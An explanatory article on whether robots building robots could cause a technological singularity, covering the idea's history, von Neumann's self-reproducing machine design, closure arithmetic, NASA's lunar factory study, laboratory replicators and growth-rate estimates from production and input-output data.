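# Self-reinforcing robot production as a technological singularity, and what it would mean for human work

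## What the idea says and where it came from

People make today's robots. They mine the metal, drive the trucks, build the factories and run the power stations, with much help from machines. In a robot production loop, robots would take over all of that work. Robots and automated factories would make more of both, and their number could grow without a larger human workforce. Some writers expect such a loop to end in a technological singularity, a point at which technical or economic growth becomes so fast that ordinary forecasting fails. Some also expect it to leave most human professions without economic value.

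In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, imagined that people have to make the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", but that those robots can then run the entire supply chain, including digging and refining minerals, driving trucks and operating factories. They would build more robots, which would build chip plants and data centres, and the rate of progress would then "obviously be quite different". Altman wrote that robots able to build other robots "aren't that far off", but he did not estimate how long the second million would take or say which step would be hardest to hand over to robots.

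### Three claims that need separate arguments

The idea combines three claims. The first is that robots and automated factories could make everything they need to produce more of themselves, with no human labour anywhere in the chain. The second is that this process speeds up, so that each doubling of the stock of machines takes less time than the one before. The third is that human professions lose their economic value, because nobody would pay a person for work that a machine does better and for less. None of these claims follows from the others, though it is easy to assume that one leads to the next.

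If robots closed the loop by doing every job in the chain, but their designs never improved, each robot would add new robots at the same rate as the robots before it. The stock would double at a fixed interval for as long as materials and energy held out. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its writers call rough, also says that constant technology gives a constant growth rate, and that the rate rises only if robots become easier to make. The doubling interval could also be long. A closed loop that doubled every 25 years would grow by about 2.8% a year, an unremarkable rate for a national economy.

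Even if the loop closed and sped up, that would not determine what happens to human work. Full automation means that machines can do every task in production at least as well and as cheaply as people, but people may still choose to pay for a human teacher or priest. Altman expects "whole classes of jobs going away" but also expects new ones to appear, partly because people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and care little about machines. So he more or less accepts the loop but rejects the strong form of the claim about professions.

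Professions could also lose their value while robot production still depends heavily on human labor. Forethought describes an early stage in which AI systems direct manual workers, for instance by watching through a worker's phone camera and giving advice in real time. Better workers might double physical output, better-run firms might triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs might double it again, for a one-time gain of roughly tenfold. The office workers, such as lawyers and programmers, would move because nobody needed them for mental work any more. People would still do most of the physical work, and there would be plenty of demand for it.

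The word "singularity" tends to blur the difference between an intelligence explosion and an industrial explosion. An intelligence explosion is AI improving AI, in software and chips. An industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production once robots replace human physical labour and build more robots. Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start later and run more slowly. Physical tasks are more varied than AI research tasks, and there is far less data on how people do them. A company can also run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one, while millions of robots take years to build. The two explosions would reinforce each other, since automated factories could supply the intelligence explosion with chips and electricity, as Altman's robots would by building chip plants.

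Forethought thinks an industrial explosion is more likely to involve an array of factories that collectively copies itself than a single robot that assembles a copy of itself. Each factory would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and many of the machines would look nothing like a person.

### Linear, exponential and finite-time growth

The doubling time is how long the stock of robots, or output, takes to double. Much of the disagreement about the loop is over how long that is and whether it shrinks. If one million robots become two million in the first year, three quite different processes could have produced that first doubling.

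In linear growth, factories staffed by people make a million robots every year, and the robots don't help make more. In exponential growth, the robots make robots, and the stock doubles every year. In finite-time growth, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three. All the doublings fit within two years, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... approaches 2.

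| Time since start | Linear | Exponential | Finite-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1 year | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| 1.5 years | 2.5 million | 2.8 million | 4 million |
| 1.75 years | 2.75 million | 3.4 million | 8 million |
| 2 years | 3 million | 4 million | no finite value |
| 10 years | 11 million | 1,024 million | no finite value |

If N is the stock of robots, t is time, and c, g and k are positive constants, linear growth is dN/dt = c. Exponential growth is dN/dt = gN, and its doubling time is always (ln 2)/g. Finite-time growth is dN/dt = kN², and its solution is N = N₀/(1 − kN₀t), where N₀ is the starting stock. The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kN₀), so N would reach infinity in finite time, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Any power of N above 1 also gives a singularity, but at a different date.

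Even in theory, the loop can accelerate without leading to a singularity. If the doublings took a year, then half a year, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, each would be faster than the last, but their total length would grow without limit, so the stock would stay finite at every date. The three columns agree after one year, so nobody can tell from a single doubling of robot numbers which process is at work.

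No real stock of robots can become infinite, so in practice a forecast of a singularity is a forecast about how abruptly growth runs into some limit. Forethought puts a rough ceiling at 100 trillion humanoids, the number that could run on 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth if each used 100 watts, about as much as a human body. Starting from one million robots, the linear process would take 100 million years to reach that ceiling, the exponential process less than 27 years, and the finite-time process just under two years.

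### Machines that multiply and minds that improve

The idea of artificial workers making more artificial workers is about a century old. In Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), the English version of the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot", an island factory produces labourers by the hundred thousand. They are chemical creatures mixed in vats, but the same economics would apply to metal robots. The factory's own bricklayers and clerks are robots. The price of a robot has fallen from $10,000 to $150 in fifteen years, halving about every two and a half years. The business manager expects every factory that does not buy robots to fail, and the builder, Alquist, adds that all the workers in the world will be unemployed. The general manager agrees and looks forward to it, because he expects goods to be practically free and nobody to be poor.

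Čapek also depicted the failure of an almost closed loop. By the epilogue, the robots have killed every human except Alquist. In one year they have dug a billion tons of coal, and they run nine million spindles day and night, but they cannot make more robots because one of the humans burnt the formula. Eight million robots died that year, and none will be left within twenty years. Economists would call the formula a bottleneck because the robots have automated nearly everything else, but their number can only fall without it.

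The word "singularity" entered the subject separately, through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), Ulam's obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their known form. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so being near the point doesn't help predict the function's value. If the two men had the technical meaning in mind, they meant that prediction would fail, not that anything would grow to infinity.

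Ulam's sentence is about technology in general, not specifically about machines that copy themselves or think. That fits von Neumann's 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, in which the problem is an accelerating industrial revolution that has run out of geographical room to expand. Von Neumann also worked on a theory of self-reproducing automata, but Ulam did not connect it with this conversation.

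The idea of a loop in which machine minds design better ones comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The feedback in his argument comes entirely from design, regardless of who mines the ore or assembles the hardware. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

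Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word Ulam had recorded, "singularity", to Good's idea of runaway growth in intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". By that standard, robots building robots would not count as a singularity, even if they covered the planet, unless some of them were more intelligent than humans.

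Vinge connected his singularity with work. He expected automation to reach higher and higher-level jobs, until truly productive work belonged to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity" and the old predictions of technological unemployment finally came true. He attributed this to the machines' intelligence rather than their number.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a mass audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) explains that Kurzweil too meant the moment when AI exceeds the collective intelligence of humanity, and that he added that people would merge with computers. He expected human-level AI in about 2029 and the merger in about 2045, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Of the five, only Čapek had production in mind. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil were writing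 about minds, and judging from one remembered conversation, von Neumann was not talking about either subject.

### What people mean by it in 2026

Several technology executives now say that the singularity has begun. Kahn lists Elon Musk in January 2026, Altman in July, and the founders of the payments company Stripe, who told their investors in August that the world had entered it on January 1st. The founders concede that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Stripe had seen a surge in new companies, with sign-ups rising 50% in a year. Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark made the fullest case in October, at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, defines the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology until people struggle to keep pace. His examples come from mathematics, drug design and software, and the only robotics among them is AI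 operating laboratory equipment. Even if Clark is right, the robot production loop could still be decades away.

Altman uses the term even more loosely. He describes progress as one smooth exponential curve that looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", while Quiroz-Gutierrez describes Kurzweil's version as an unmistakable break. An exponential curve looks the way Altman describes from every point along it, so no date on it is special, and it is not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

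The older, Čapek-like sense survives mainly in talk about humanoid robots. In February 2026, Musk wrote that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, would be the first "Von Neumann machine" (one that can reproduce itself) and "capable of building civilization by itself on any viable planet" (Finviz, 2026). Musk is claiming complete closure, a much stronger claim than Altman's, because robots on another planet would have no existing mines or power stations to start from.

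### Which evidence bears on which claim

Whether the loop can close is first an engineering question. Designs for self-copying machines, and the few partial versions built in laboratories, are evidence about whether anything rules it out and which parts are hardest to make. They are little help in estimating speed, for which production data are a better guide. Comparing the value of a country's factories with their annual output gives a rough doubling time, assuming robots can replace the workers in those factories. Forethought's first guess is a doubling time of about a year.

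Economists usually assume some degree of automation in their models and work out what follows for growth and wages. They can use these models to test whether the claim about professions follows from the other two, but not whether robots will ever be good enough. We can only learn from actual factories how much of the chain runs without people in late 2026. Employment records show how robots and AI have affected jobs so far, while machines still depend on people at many steps, and may be a poor guide to a world in which they don't. In surveys, economists, AI experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) have given probabilities for these outcomes, but nobody has a track record in forecasting an industrial explosion because there has never been one.

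## Designs and laboratory demonstrations of machines that copy themselves

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), which reports on a 1980 summer study, describes two of the earliest objections to machines that copy themselves, both of them logical. The first is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. For example, an assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars will build an assembly line. The second is that a machine needs a complete description of itself to make a copy. Since the description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, which he worked on from the 1940s, answers both objections.

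### Von Neumann's scheme

The machine has four parts. A constructor reads a description and builds whatever it specifies out of parts lying around. A copier duplicates any description without acting on it. A controller switches the other two on and off. The fourth part is the description itself, stored on a tape, which covers the constructor, copier and controller but leaves out the tape. Reproduction then takes three steps:

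1. The controller starts the constructor, which follows the tape and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
2. The controller starts the copier, which goes through the same tape again and duplicates it symbol by symbol.
3. The controller puts the new tape into the new machine and switches it on.

The machine avoids an endless regress by using the tape in two ways, following its instructions and copying it. If it only followed the instructions, its offspring would have no tape unless the instructions included a description of the tape, which would start the regress. Copying the tape prevents this because the copier needs no description of what it copies, much as a photocopier can duplicate a page in any language. Copying alone, however, would produce more tapes and no machines. A living cell also uses its DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it.

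In symbols, the whole machine is A + B + C + φ(A + B + C), where A is the constructor, B the copier, C the controller and φ(X) a tape that describes X. A builds a new A + B + C from the tape, and B copies the tape to complete the offspring. If the tape also describes another device F, so that it is φ(A + B + C + F), the offspring will have F although the parent did not, and so will every later generation. A machine can therefore make something more complex than itself, and F could be something useful, such as a digger.

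Von Neumann described this machine in two settings. In the first, a robot arm floating in a "sea" of spare parts picks up a part, checks it against the tape, and joins it to the others if it is right or throws it back if it is wrong. He never worked this version out rigorously, and at Ulam's suggestion he turned to a grid of squares for a proof. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. In this grid he designed a computer with a construction arm that could lay out any pattern of inactive squares, including a copy of the whole machine, and then activate it.

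The proof settles the logical question but has little bearing on factories. The grid has no ore or friction, and blank squares are available everywhere. The sea of parts consists of components someone has already made. Von Neumann knew that a designer could make the problem trivial by choosing complicated enough parts. NASA's team gave the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. So for any demonstration, it is worth asking how much work went into the parts before the machine got them.

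### Closure and its arithmetic

Engineers measure how fully a production system can copy itself by its closure, the share of what it needs for the copy that it can make itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of proposed and existing replicators, discusses several kinds. Materials closure means the system can extract and process every substance it is made of. Parts closure means it can make and assemble every component. Energy closure means it can supply its own power in the right form. Information closure means it can control all of this without outside direction. The system also has to make enough of each thing it needs, and make it quickly enough.

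A system can have one kind of closure and lack another. Čapek's robots could mine and spin without people, but they had lost the formula for making robots, so they lacked information closure. Freitas and Merkle offer computer viruses as proof that complete information closure is possible. This is weak evidence that factories could achieve it, because a virus only has to copy a file inside a computer that people have built and powered.

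Parts closure can fail because each new machine may need parts that require still more machines. According to NASA, the list of parts ends only if making each kind of part requires, on average, fewer than one new kind. If a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part and each adds an average of half a new kind, the full list is 1,000 + 500 + 250 + ..., or 2,000 kinds. If each adds 0.9, the total is 10,000, and if each adds 1 or more, the list never ends.

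A system with partial closure makes only a share c of its own machinery by weight, so M tonnes of new machinery require (1 − c)M tonnes of imports, and each imported tonne supports 1/(1 − c) tonnes of new machinery. In the table below, the stock starts at one million tonnes and doubles every year, so it adds 512 million tonnes in the tenth year.

| Closure (c) | Machinery per imported tonne | Imports needed in the tenth year |
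|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 tonnes | 256 million tonnes |
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 51 million tonnes |
| 96% | 25 tonnes | 20 million tonnes |
| 99% | 100 tonnes | 5.1 million tonnes |
| 99.9% | 1,000 tonnes | 0.5 million tonnes |
| 100% | no limit | none |

In every row but the last, imports have to double each year along with the machinery. If imports stay constant, growth is linear, however close c is to 1, and it stops once machines wear out as fast as new ones arrive. At 99% closure, 1,000 tonnes of imports a year would support 100,000 tonnes of new machinery a year. If machines last ten years, the stock would level off at a million tonnes.

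Measuring closure by weight can also be misleading. The chips in a robot make up very little of its weight, so a group of factories that made everything except chips might have 99.9% closure and still be unable to finish a working robot once chip deliveries stopped.

### NASA's lunar factory

The 1980 summer study is the best-known attempt to design a replicator from ordinary industrial equipment. NASA's team proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" on the Moon. Mining robots would dig up soil, and a chemical plant would separate it into elements using hydrofluoric acid. A fabrication section would make electronics and cast and laser-cut parts from metal and basalt, and robots would assemble the parts. Other robots would melt soil into slabs for the factory floor, and a canopy of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts. After a year of unpacking, the seed would be a disc-shaped factory 120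 metres across that could make 100 tonnes of its own components each year.

The team assumed both the 100 tonnes and the year at the outset. It chose the mass partly because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much, and partly because a former head of NASA had used the figure in public. It chose the year for "reasons similar to the above". It then estimated the mass of each subsystem, got a total of 63 to 146 tonnes, and took this as tentative support for the design, while calling the numbers crude. The total leaves out the chip-making plant, which the team's main table lists at 3 tonnes and, according to Freitas and Merkle, an appendix to the same study lists at 7.

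The study's growth table also counts each working year as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the two-week lunar nights. With one doubling per working year, output would reach 51,200 tonnes a year after ten working years. The study prefers a figure of about a million tonnes, which requires all the existing factories to work together on each new one. This assumes a thousand factories could build the next one in about nine hours, a thousand times as fast as a single factory could. The study is better evidence about what a replicator would need than about how fast it would grow.

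Freitas and Merkle report that the lunar factory's design goal was 100% closure for materials, parts and energy. Freitas co-edited the NASA report, so this is an insider's account. The range of 90–96% sometimes given for the lunar factory comes from earlier studies of space factories that were not meant to copy themselves. After the seed landed, the factory would import nothing except perhaps instructions, since the team allowed for people on Earth to operate it by remote control.

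The team supported this goal with numbers only for materials, calculating how many tonnes of lunar soil the factory would have to process for each tonne of machinery. For any one element, the answer is its share of the machinery divided by its share of the soil and by the fraction the plant recovers, which the team set at 93%. The element that needs the most soil determines the total. Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil, so machinery that was half iron would need about 4 tonnes of soil per tonne. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million, so machinery with just 1% copper would need about 750 tonnes.

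With the 84 elements in the team's estimate for US industry, that total came to 2,984 tonnes of soil per tonne of machinery. The team cut this to 45 tonnes by designing the factory around 18 elements. With either set of elements, the factory could have reached more than 90% closure with 14 tonnes or less. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who described the same factory, concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% closure and import the rest from Earth as "vitamins", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The materials problem is milder on Earth because mines start from ores much richer than average soil.

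To demonstrate parts closure, the team would have needed an inventory of every screw, spring and rod in the factory, along with the machines to make them. Instead, it argued that a simple set of machines could plausibly make all the parts. The study therefore found no obstacle in principle, but it did not produce a buildable design.

### What laboratories have built

Simple mechanical devices that copy themselves in specially prepared surroundings date from the 1950s. More recent machines can either make some of their own parts or assemble themselves from ready-made modules, but not both.

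RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, prints only the plastic components of another RepRap. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, Ellery (2016) notes that people still have to supply the threaded metal rods, joints, motors, electronics and sensors, assemble the printer, and provide the plastic and power. Ellery considers the motor the key missing part, because lathes, pumps, diggers and printers are all arrangements of motors. A prototype motor with printed plastic parts had too much friction, and a metal version turned only about once a second. Ellery then printed the steel core of a conventional motor, but still had to wind the wire and assemble the motor separately. He saw no fundamental obstacle but expected a lengthy process.

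In 2005, Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and two colleagues at Cornell demonstrated self-reproduction with robots made of motorised cubes. The robots assembled copies of themselves, but only from cubes that people had already built. Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues (2022), in *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, warn that such complex modules can make this approach hard to scale up.

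A system developed at MIT uses robots that walk like inchworms over a lattice of small blocks and are themselves made from compatible blocks. The researchers calculated that copying would speed up construction. A cube n blocks wide contains n³ blocks, and one robot has to carry each block a distance that grows with n, so the job takes time proportional to n⁴. If the robot first makes n robots, the time becomes roughly proportional to n³. But the robots copied themselves only in simulation. Neil Gershenfeld, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a fully autonomous version was still years away.

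Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld (2024), in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, explain that the magnets holding the 2022 robot's modules together were too weak for self-reproduction. They replaced the magnets with solder joints that the robot melts and lets cool, which takes about six minutes per joint. One robot then assembled a second from eight modules. When the first robot could no longer reach the next position, the half-built one moved closer to help. Once the second was complete, the two robots built a small beam together. A person fed in the modules by hand, and each module contained a commercial servo motor and a microcontroller. *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025) describes two robots building a bench, each supplied with blocks from its own feed.

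*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments at Columbia University with 28-centimetre magnetic bars that crawl by stretching and shrinking. Six bars joined into a triangle and a star, which merged and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar to use as a walking stick, which helped it move about two-thirds faster down a slope. It could also replace a dead bar with a fresh one. In the experiment closest to reproduction, a finished robot lifted loose bars so that they could form another tetrahedron.

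All this took a good deal of human help. An operator controlled the bars from a keyboard. The researchers ran 61 trials to find a setup in which one robot could help another form, and the final setup worked in three of ten attempts. Each bar contains off-the-shelf components that cost more than $200 in total. The researchers' definition of robot metabolism allows robots to take in ready-made robot parts, so it does not require parts closure.

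By von Neumann's standard, these robots do much more than insert a fuse, but most of the work has already gone into the parts they receive. The experiments show that machines can assemble working machines of their own kind, at least from modules designed for the purpose. They are not evidence that machines can close an industrial supply chain, because the modules still depend on existing mines, chip plants and motor factories.

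### Why the replicator would be a network

Chip-making is the clearest reason not to expect a single robot that copies itself. Ellery puts the cost of a modern chip plant at around $10 billion and counts about 30 physical and chemical processes in it. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as a chip. A robot containing everything needed to copy itself would have to include such a plant, whereas one plant can serve many robots. The same is true of steelworks and chemical plants. NASA's seed needed two acid-processing units weighing over a tonne each, which is close to the smallest practical size.

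There are two ways to avoid this, both with drawbacks. Ellery would leave out modern chips and consider relays and vacuum tubes, which are easier to make from lunar materials. That improves closure but gives up the computing power advanced robots need. Freitas and Merkle point to molecular manufacturing, in which a tiny arm of about four million atoms would build its own weight in parts in four seconds, but the arm exists only as a design. With ordinary industrial technology, the realistic replicator is the array of specialised factories that Forethought expects. For Optimus to build a civilisation by itself, as Musk imagines, it would need a similar array, even if humanoids did all the work in it.

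Ford's River Rouge complex, begun in 1918, came close to closure for one product, meaning that it could make nearly every part of a car itself. Freitas and Merkle describe how it turned ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations into finished cars. A replicator would also have to make every part of the furnaces, presses and lathes that make the cars, which is harder.

As an example of complete closure, Freitas and Merkle cite the systems engineer George Friedman, who argued that American factories, taken together, must be able to make more American factories, "or where else did they come from?" World industry is a safer example, because the United States imports a lot of machinery. Critics object that such an economy includes people. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system that builds all of its own structure counts as self-replicating even if humans control it. That definition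 is reasonable, but a system that meets it may still need people, and the robot production loop is supposed to run without them.

Nobody knows how much smaller than world industry a closed network could be. In *Self-replicating systems*, Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980) argued that all existing machines consist of a finite number of parts, so a finite number of machines can make them all. That is true, but the number could be enormous. Freitas and Zachary wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown".

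Closure also depends on where the boundary lies. A single robot factory has low closure because its steel, chips and electricity come from outside. World industry has full closure in materials, parts and energy, since there is nowhere else to import from, but it still depends on human work. The arithmetic for imported parts applies to that work too. If robots took over 99% of today's human hours in production, the same human workforce could support an industry a hundred times as large. Industry could grow beyond that only with more workers, higher productivity, or robots that took over part of the last 1%.

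## How fast the loop could run, calculated from production data

If robots took over the last 1% too, industrial growth would be limited by how long mines, factories and power stations take to produce as much equipment as they contain, and no longer by the size of the workforce. Three calculations from prices and production statistics put that time at roughly a year or two with today's technology. All three assume full automation, so they are not evidence that it will happen.

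### How soon a robot pays for itself

Forethought's Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human manual workers, for the one-time gain of about tenfold described earlier. In the second, robots replace those workers, which closes the loop. In the third, atomic-scale machines build almost anything, and the doubling time might shrink to days or weeks. The evidence for that figure comes from animals with brains. In good conditions, fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks. Animals are very different from steelworks, though, and the calculations below concern the start of the second stage.

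The simplest calculation is of how long a robot must work to pay for another robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and Forethought assumes that good direction by AI would also make it twice as productive per hour as the average worker. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year. Humanoids cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to make, and Davidson and Hadshar use $100,000. At that cost, a robot would pay for another in 0.42 years, or about five months.

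They then argue that five months is too short. The cost of a robot today includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubles every year, the number of factories must too, so a single year's robots must cover the whole cost of a factory, ten times the usual share. With a doubling time of two years, they must cover five times the usual share. Even if factory costs made up the entire $100,000, a robot would then cost $500,000 and do $480,000 of work in the two years, roughly covering its cost.

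Building factories faster also costs more. A new factory normally takes one or two years to build, and a five-month doubling would require new ones within weeks. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. It then shortens the estimate to about a year or less, reasoning that AI would do the engineering and management that may account for half the cost of a robot.

This method's weakness is that it relies on today's wages. People earn $40,000 for manual work partly because the number of workers is limited. If robots became plentiful, the price of their work would fall, and each robot would take longer to earn back its cost even though it could build just as much as before. The payback time is therefore a good guide to whether an investor would buy the first robots, but not to how fast robots could build more robots once there were a million of them. Forethought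 gives this method less weight than its second one.

### Comparing factories with what they make

The second method leaves out wages and compares the value of factories with the value of their output. In 2022, US manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value. (Forethought's note gives these figures in billions, which must be a slip.) If all the output had been new plant and machinery, manufacturers would have needed about 2.1 years (5.4/2.6) to match what they already had. If the new plant could start work immediately, capital would grow at a continuously compounded rate of 48% a year and double in 1.4 years. Wear would lengthen the doubling time, since some of the output would have to replace old machines.

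Forethought adjusts its estimate of a two-year doubling time. The estimate excludes the cost of labour, which is very roughly half the cost of making physical capital, and the robots that replace workers would also cost money. Including that cost lengthens the doubling time, while running automated factories day and night could shorten it. Better management by AI might then cut it by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. Most of the reduction comes from this last factor, which is a guess.

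A larger problem is that manufacturing cannot reproduce itself alone. It buys ore, electricity, transport and buildings from other industries, and the $5.4 trillion does not include their mines, power stations and lorries. Much of the $2.6 trillion was food, medicine and other goods that are no use for building a factory. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought also points out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years, but each of those was a single product drawing on a much larger economy, and in an industrial explosion the rest of that economy would have to grow as quickly too.

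### Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, has tried to account for the whole supply chain. His four-part series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses input-output tables, in which a government records what every industry buys from every other. One entry might give the value of the electricity that goes into a dollar of aluminium. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could mobilise for war, according to Binder's article *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

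The tables are useful here because they can yield the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. An economy with only two industries, steel and machines, is enough to show how. Suppose that:

- a machine in the steelworks makes 10 tonnes of steel a year;
- a machine in the machine shop makes one new machine a year and uses 10 tonnes of steel to do it;
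- a tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose an economy has 100 machines, half in each industry. In a year, the steelworks makes 500 tonnes of steel, which is what the machine shop needs to make 50 machines. Ten machines wear out, so the stock grows by 40, or 40%. Any other split is slower. With 80 machines in the steelworks and 20 in the shop, the economy has more steel than it can use and gets only 20 new machines. With 20 in the steelworks and 80 in the shop, most of the shop stands idle for lack of steel, and the economy again gets only 20 new machines. The maximum growth rate is therefore 0.4 a year.

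Let S be the annual output of steel and M the annual output of machines. The economy needs S/10 machines to make the steel and M machines to make the machines, for a total stock of S/10 + M. New machines must cover wear and growth, so M = (0.1 + g)(S/10 + M), where g is the growth rate. All the steel goes into machines, so S = 10M. Substituting gives M = (0.1 + g)(2M), so g = 0.4.

For many industries, the same balance is x = Ax + Dx + gBx, where x is the list of annual outputs. For each unit of annual output, the matrix A gives the materials each industry uses up, B gives the equipment and buildings it needs, and D gives the part of these it must replace each year. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of g that satisfies the equation with a positive output in every industry. Growth at rate g compounds continuously because new machines start work as soon as they are built. At 0.4 a year,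 100 machines become about 149 after a year rather than 140, and the number doubles in (ln 2)/0.4, or 1.7 years.

The example has no workers. If every machine needed a human attendant and there were only 100 people, the 101st machine would be useless and growth would stop. A robot that could do the attendant's job would remove this limit, because more robots can be manufactured. If each robot cost a tenth as much as a machine, the output that would have bought 50 machines would buy about 45 machines with attendants. Ten of these pairs would replace worn-out ones, so growth would fall only from 40% to about 35%.

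### Binder's estimate for the United States

Binder applies this method to the US tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries. He adds roads, water systems and public power stations to the capital that industry needs, which raises the total from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. He initially sets household consumption and exports to zero. Instead of paying workers, each industry buys robots at $30,000 each and computing from data centres. One robot working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers, and a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130.

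If plants work as much as they do now, the economy grows at a rate of 0.56 a year and doubles in 1.2 years. If they run at the rates their managers say they could sustain in an emergency, day and night with stops for maintenance, the growth rate is 0.79 a year and the economy doubles in about ten and a half months. Running every plant for all 168 hours of the week would raise the rate to 1.26 a year. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two cases, because robots could maintain machines faster than human crews but furnaces would still have to cool.

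In an economy with self-reinforcing robot production, construction would make up about 20% of output, compared with 5% today, and machinery 17%, compared with 1%. Robot manufacturing would make up 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. A $30,000 robot working around the clock at a wage of $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, but the economy would take about a year to double because the steelworks, buildings and power stations have to double as well.

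### What happens when the assumptions get worse

If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls from 0.56 to 0.33 at today's working hours and from 0.79 to 0.46 at emergency rates. The doubling time in the emergency case rises from under 11 months to 18. That is still fast growth, but the slowdown is hard to reconcile with Binder's article, which describes the effect of a tenfold increase as insignificant.

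**Depletion.** As miners exhaust the best deposits, they need more equipment for each tonne of metal. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much capital, and iron mines about one and a half times. Together, these increases would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Depletion matters most for copper, whose average ore grade has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. Since nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, doubling the stock of machines means mining about as much copper as has been mined in all of history. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, although it makes motors and cables bulkier.

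Oil is a bigger problem than metal. People have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and building four times today's capital stock would use up most of the rest. If oil and gas production needed five times as much capital, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58.

An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would have to build solar farms or nuclear plants, which need more capital for the same energy. Using forecast costs for 2030, Binder calculates a growth rate of 0.45 a year for a grid run on solar power with four hours of battery storage, and 0.50 for nuclear. At 2023 costs, the solar figure is 0.37, a doubling time of almost two years. Four hours of storage would not keep a factory running through a winter night, so the growth rate on solar power alone would be lower.

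**Construction lags.** A half-finished factory produces nothing, so construction time slows growth. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, equipment put to work now would multiply about fivefold in two years, and materials that sit on a building site for those two years miss that growth. Binder assumes that the average brick or beam is tied up for about half the building period, since the last of them arrive just before the end. With an average lag of two years for structures, the growth rate drops from 0.79 to 0.49. He prefers to assume six months for structures and one month for equipment. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so this is demanding but has been done.

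**Consumption.** People would want to consume some of the output. According to Binder, an economy that reinvested only half of its output would double about every 20 months, and so would the flow of goods to people.

The table adds these changes one after another. It gives growth rates per year, with doubling times in brackets.

| Assumptions so far | Today's working hours | Emergency rates | Every hour of the week |
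|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 1.38 (0.5 years) |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 1.26 (0.6 years) |
| Mines and wells need twice the capital | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) | 1.20 (0.6 years) |
| Building and delivery take time | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (0.7 years) |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

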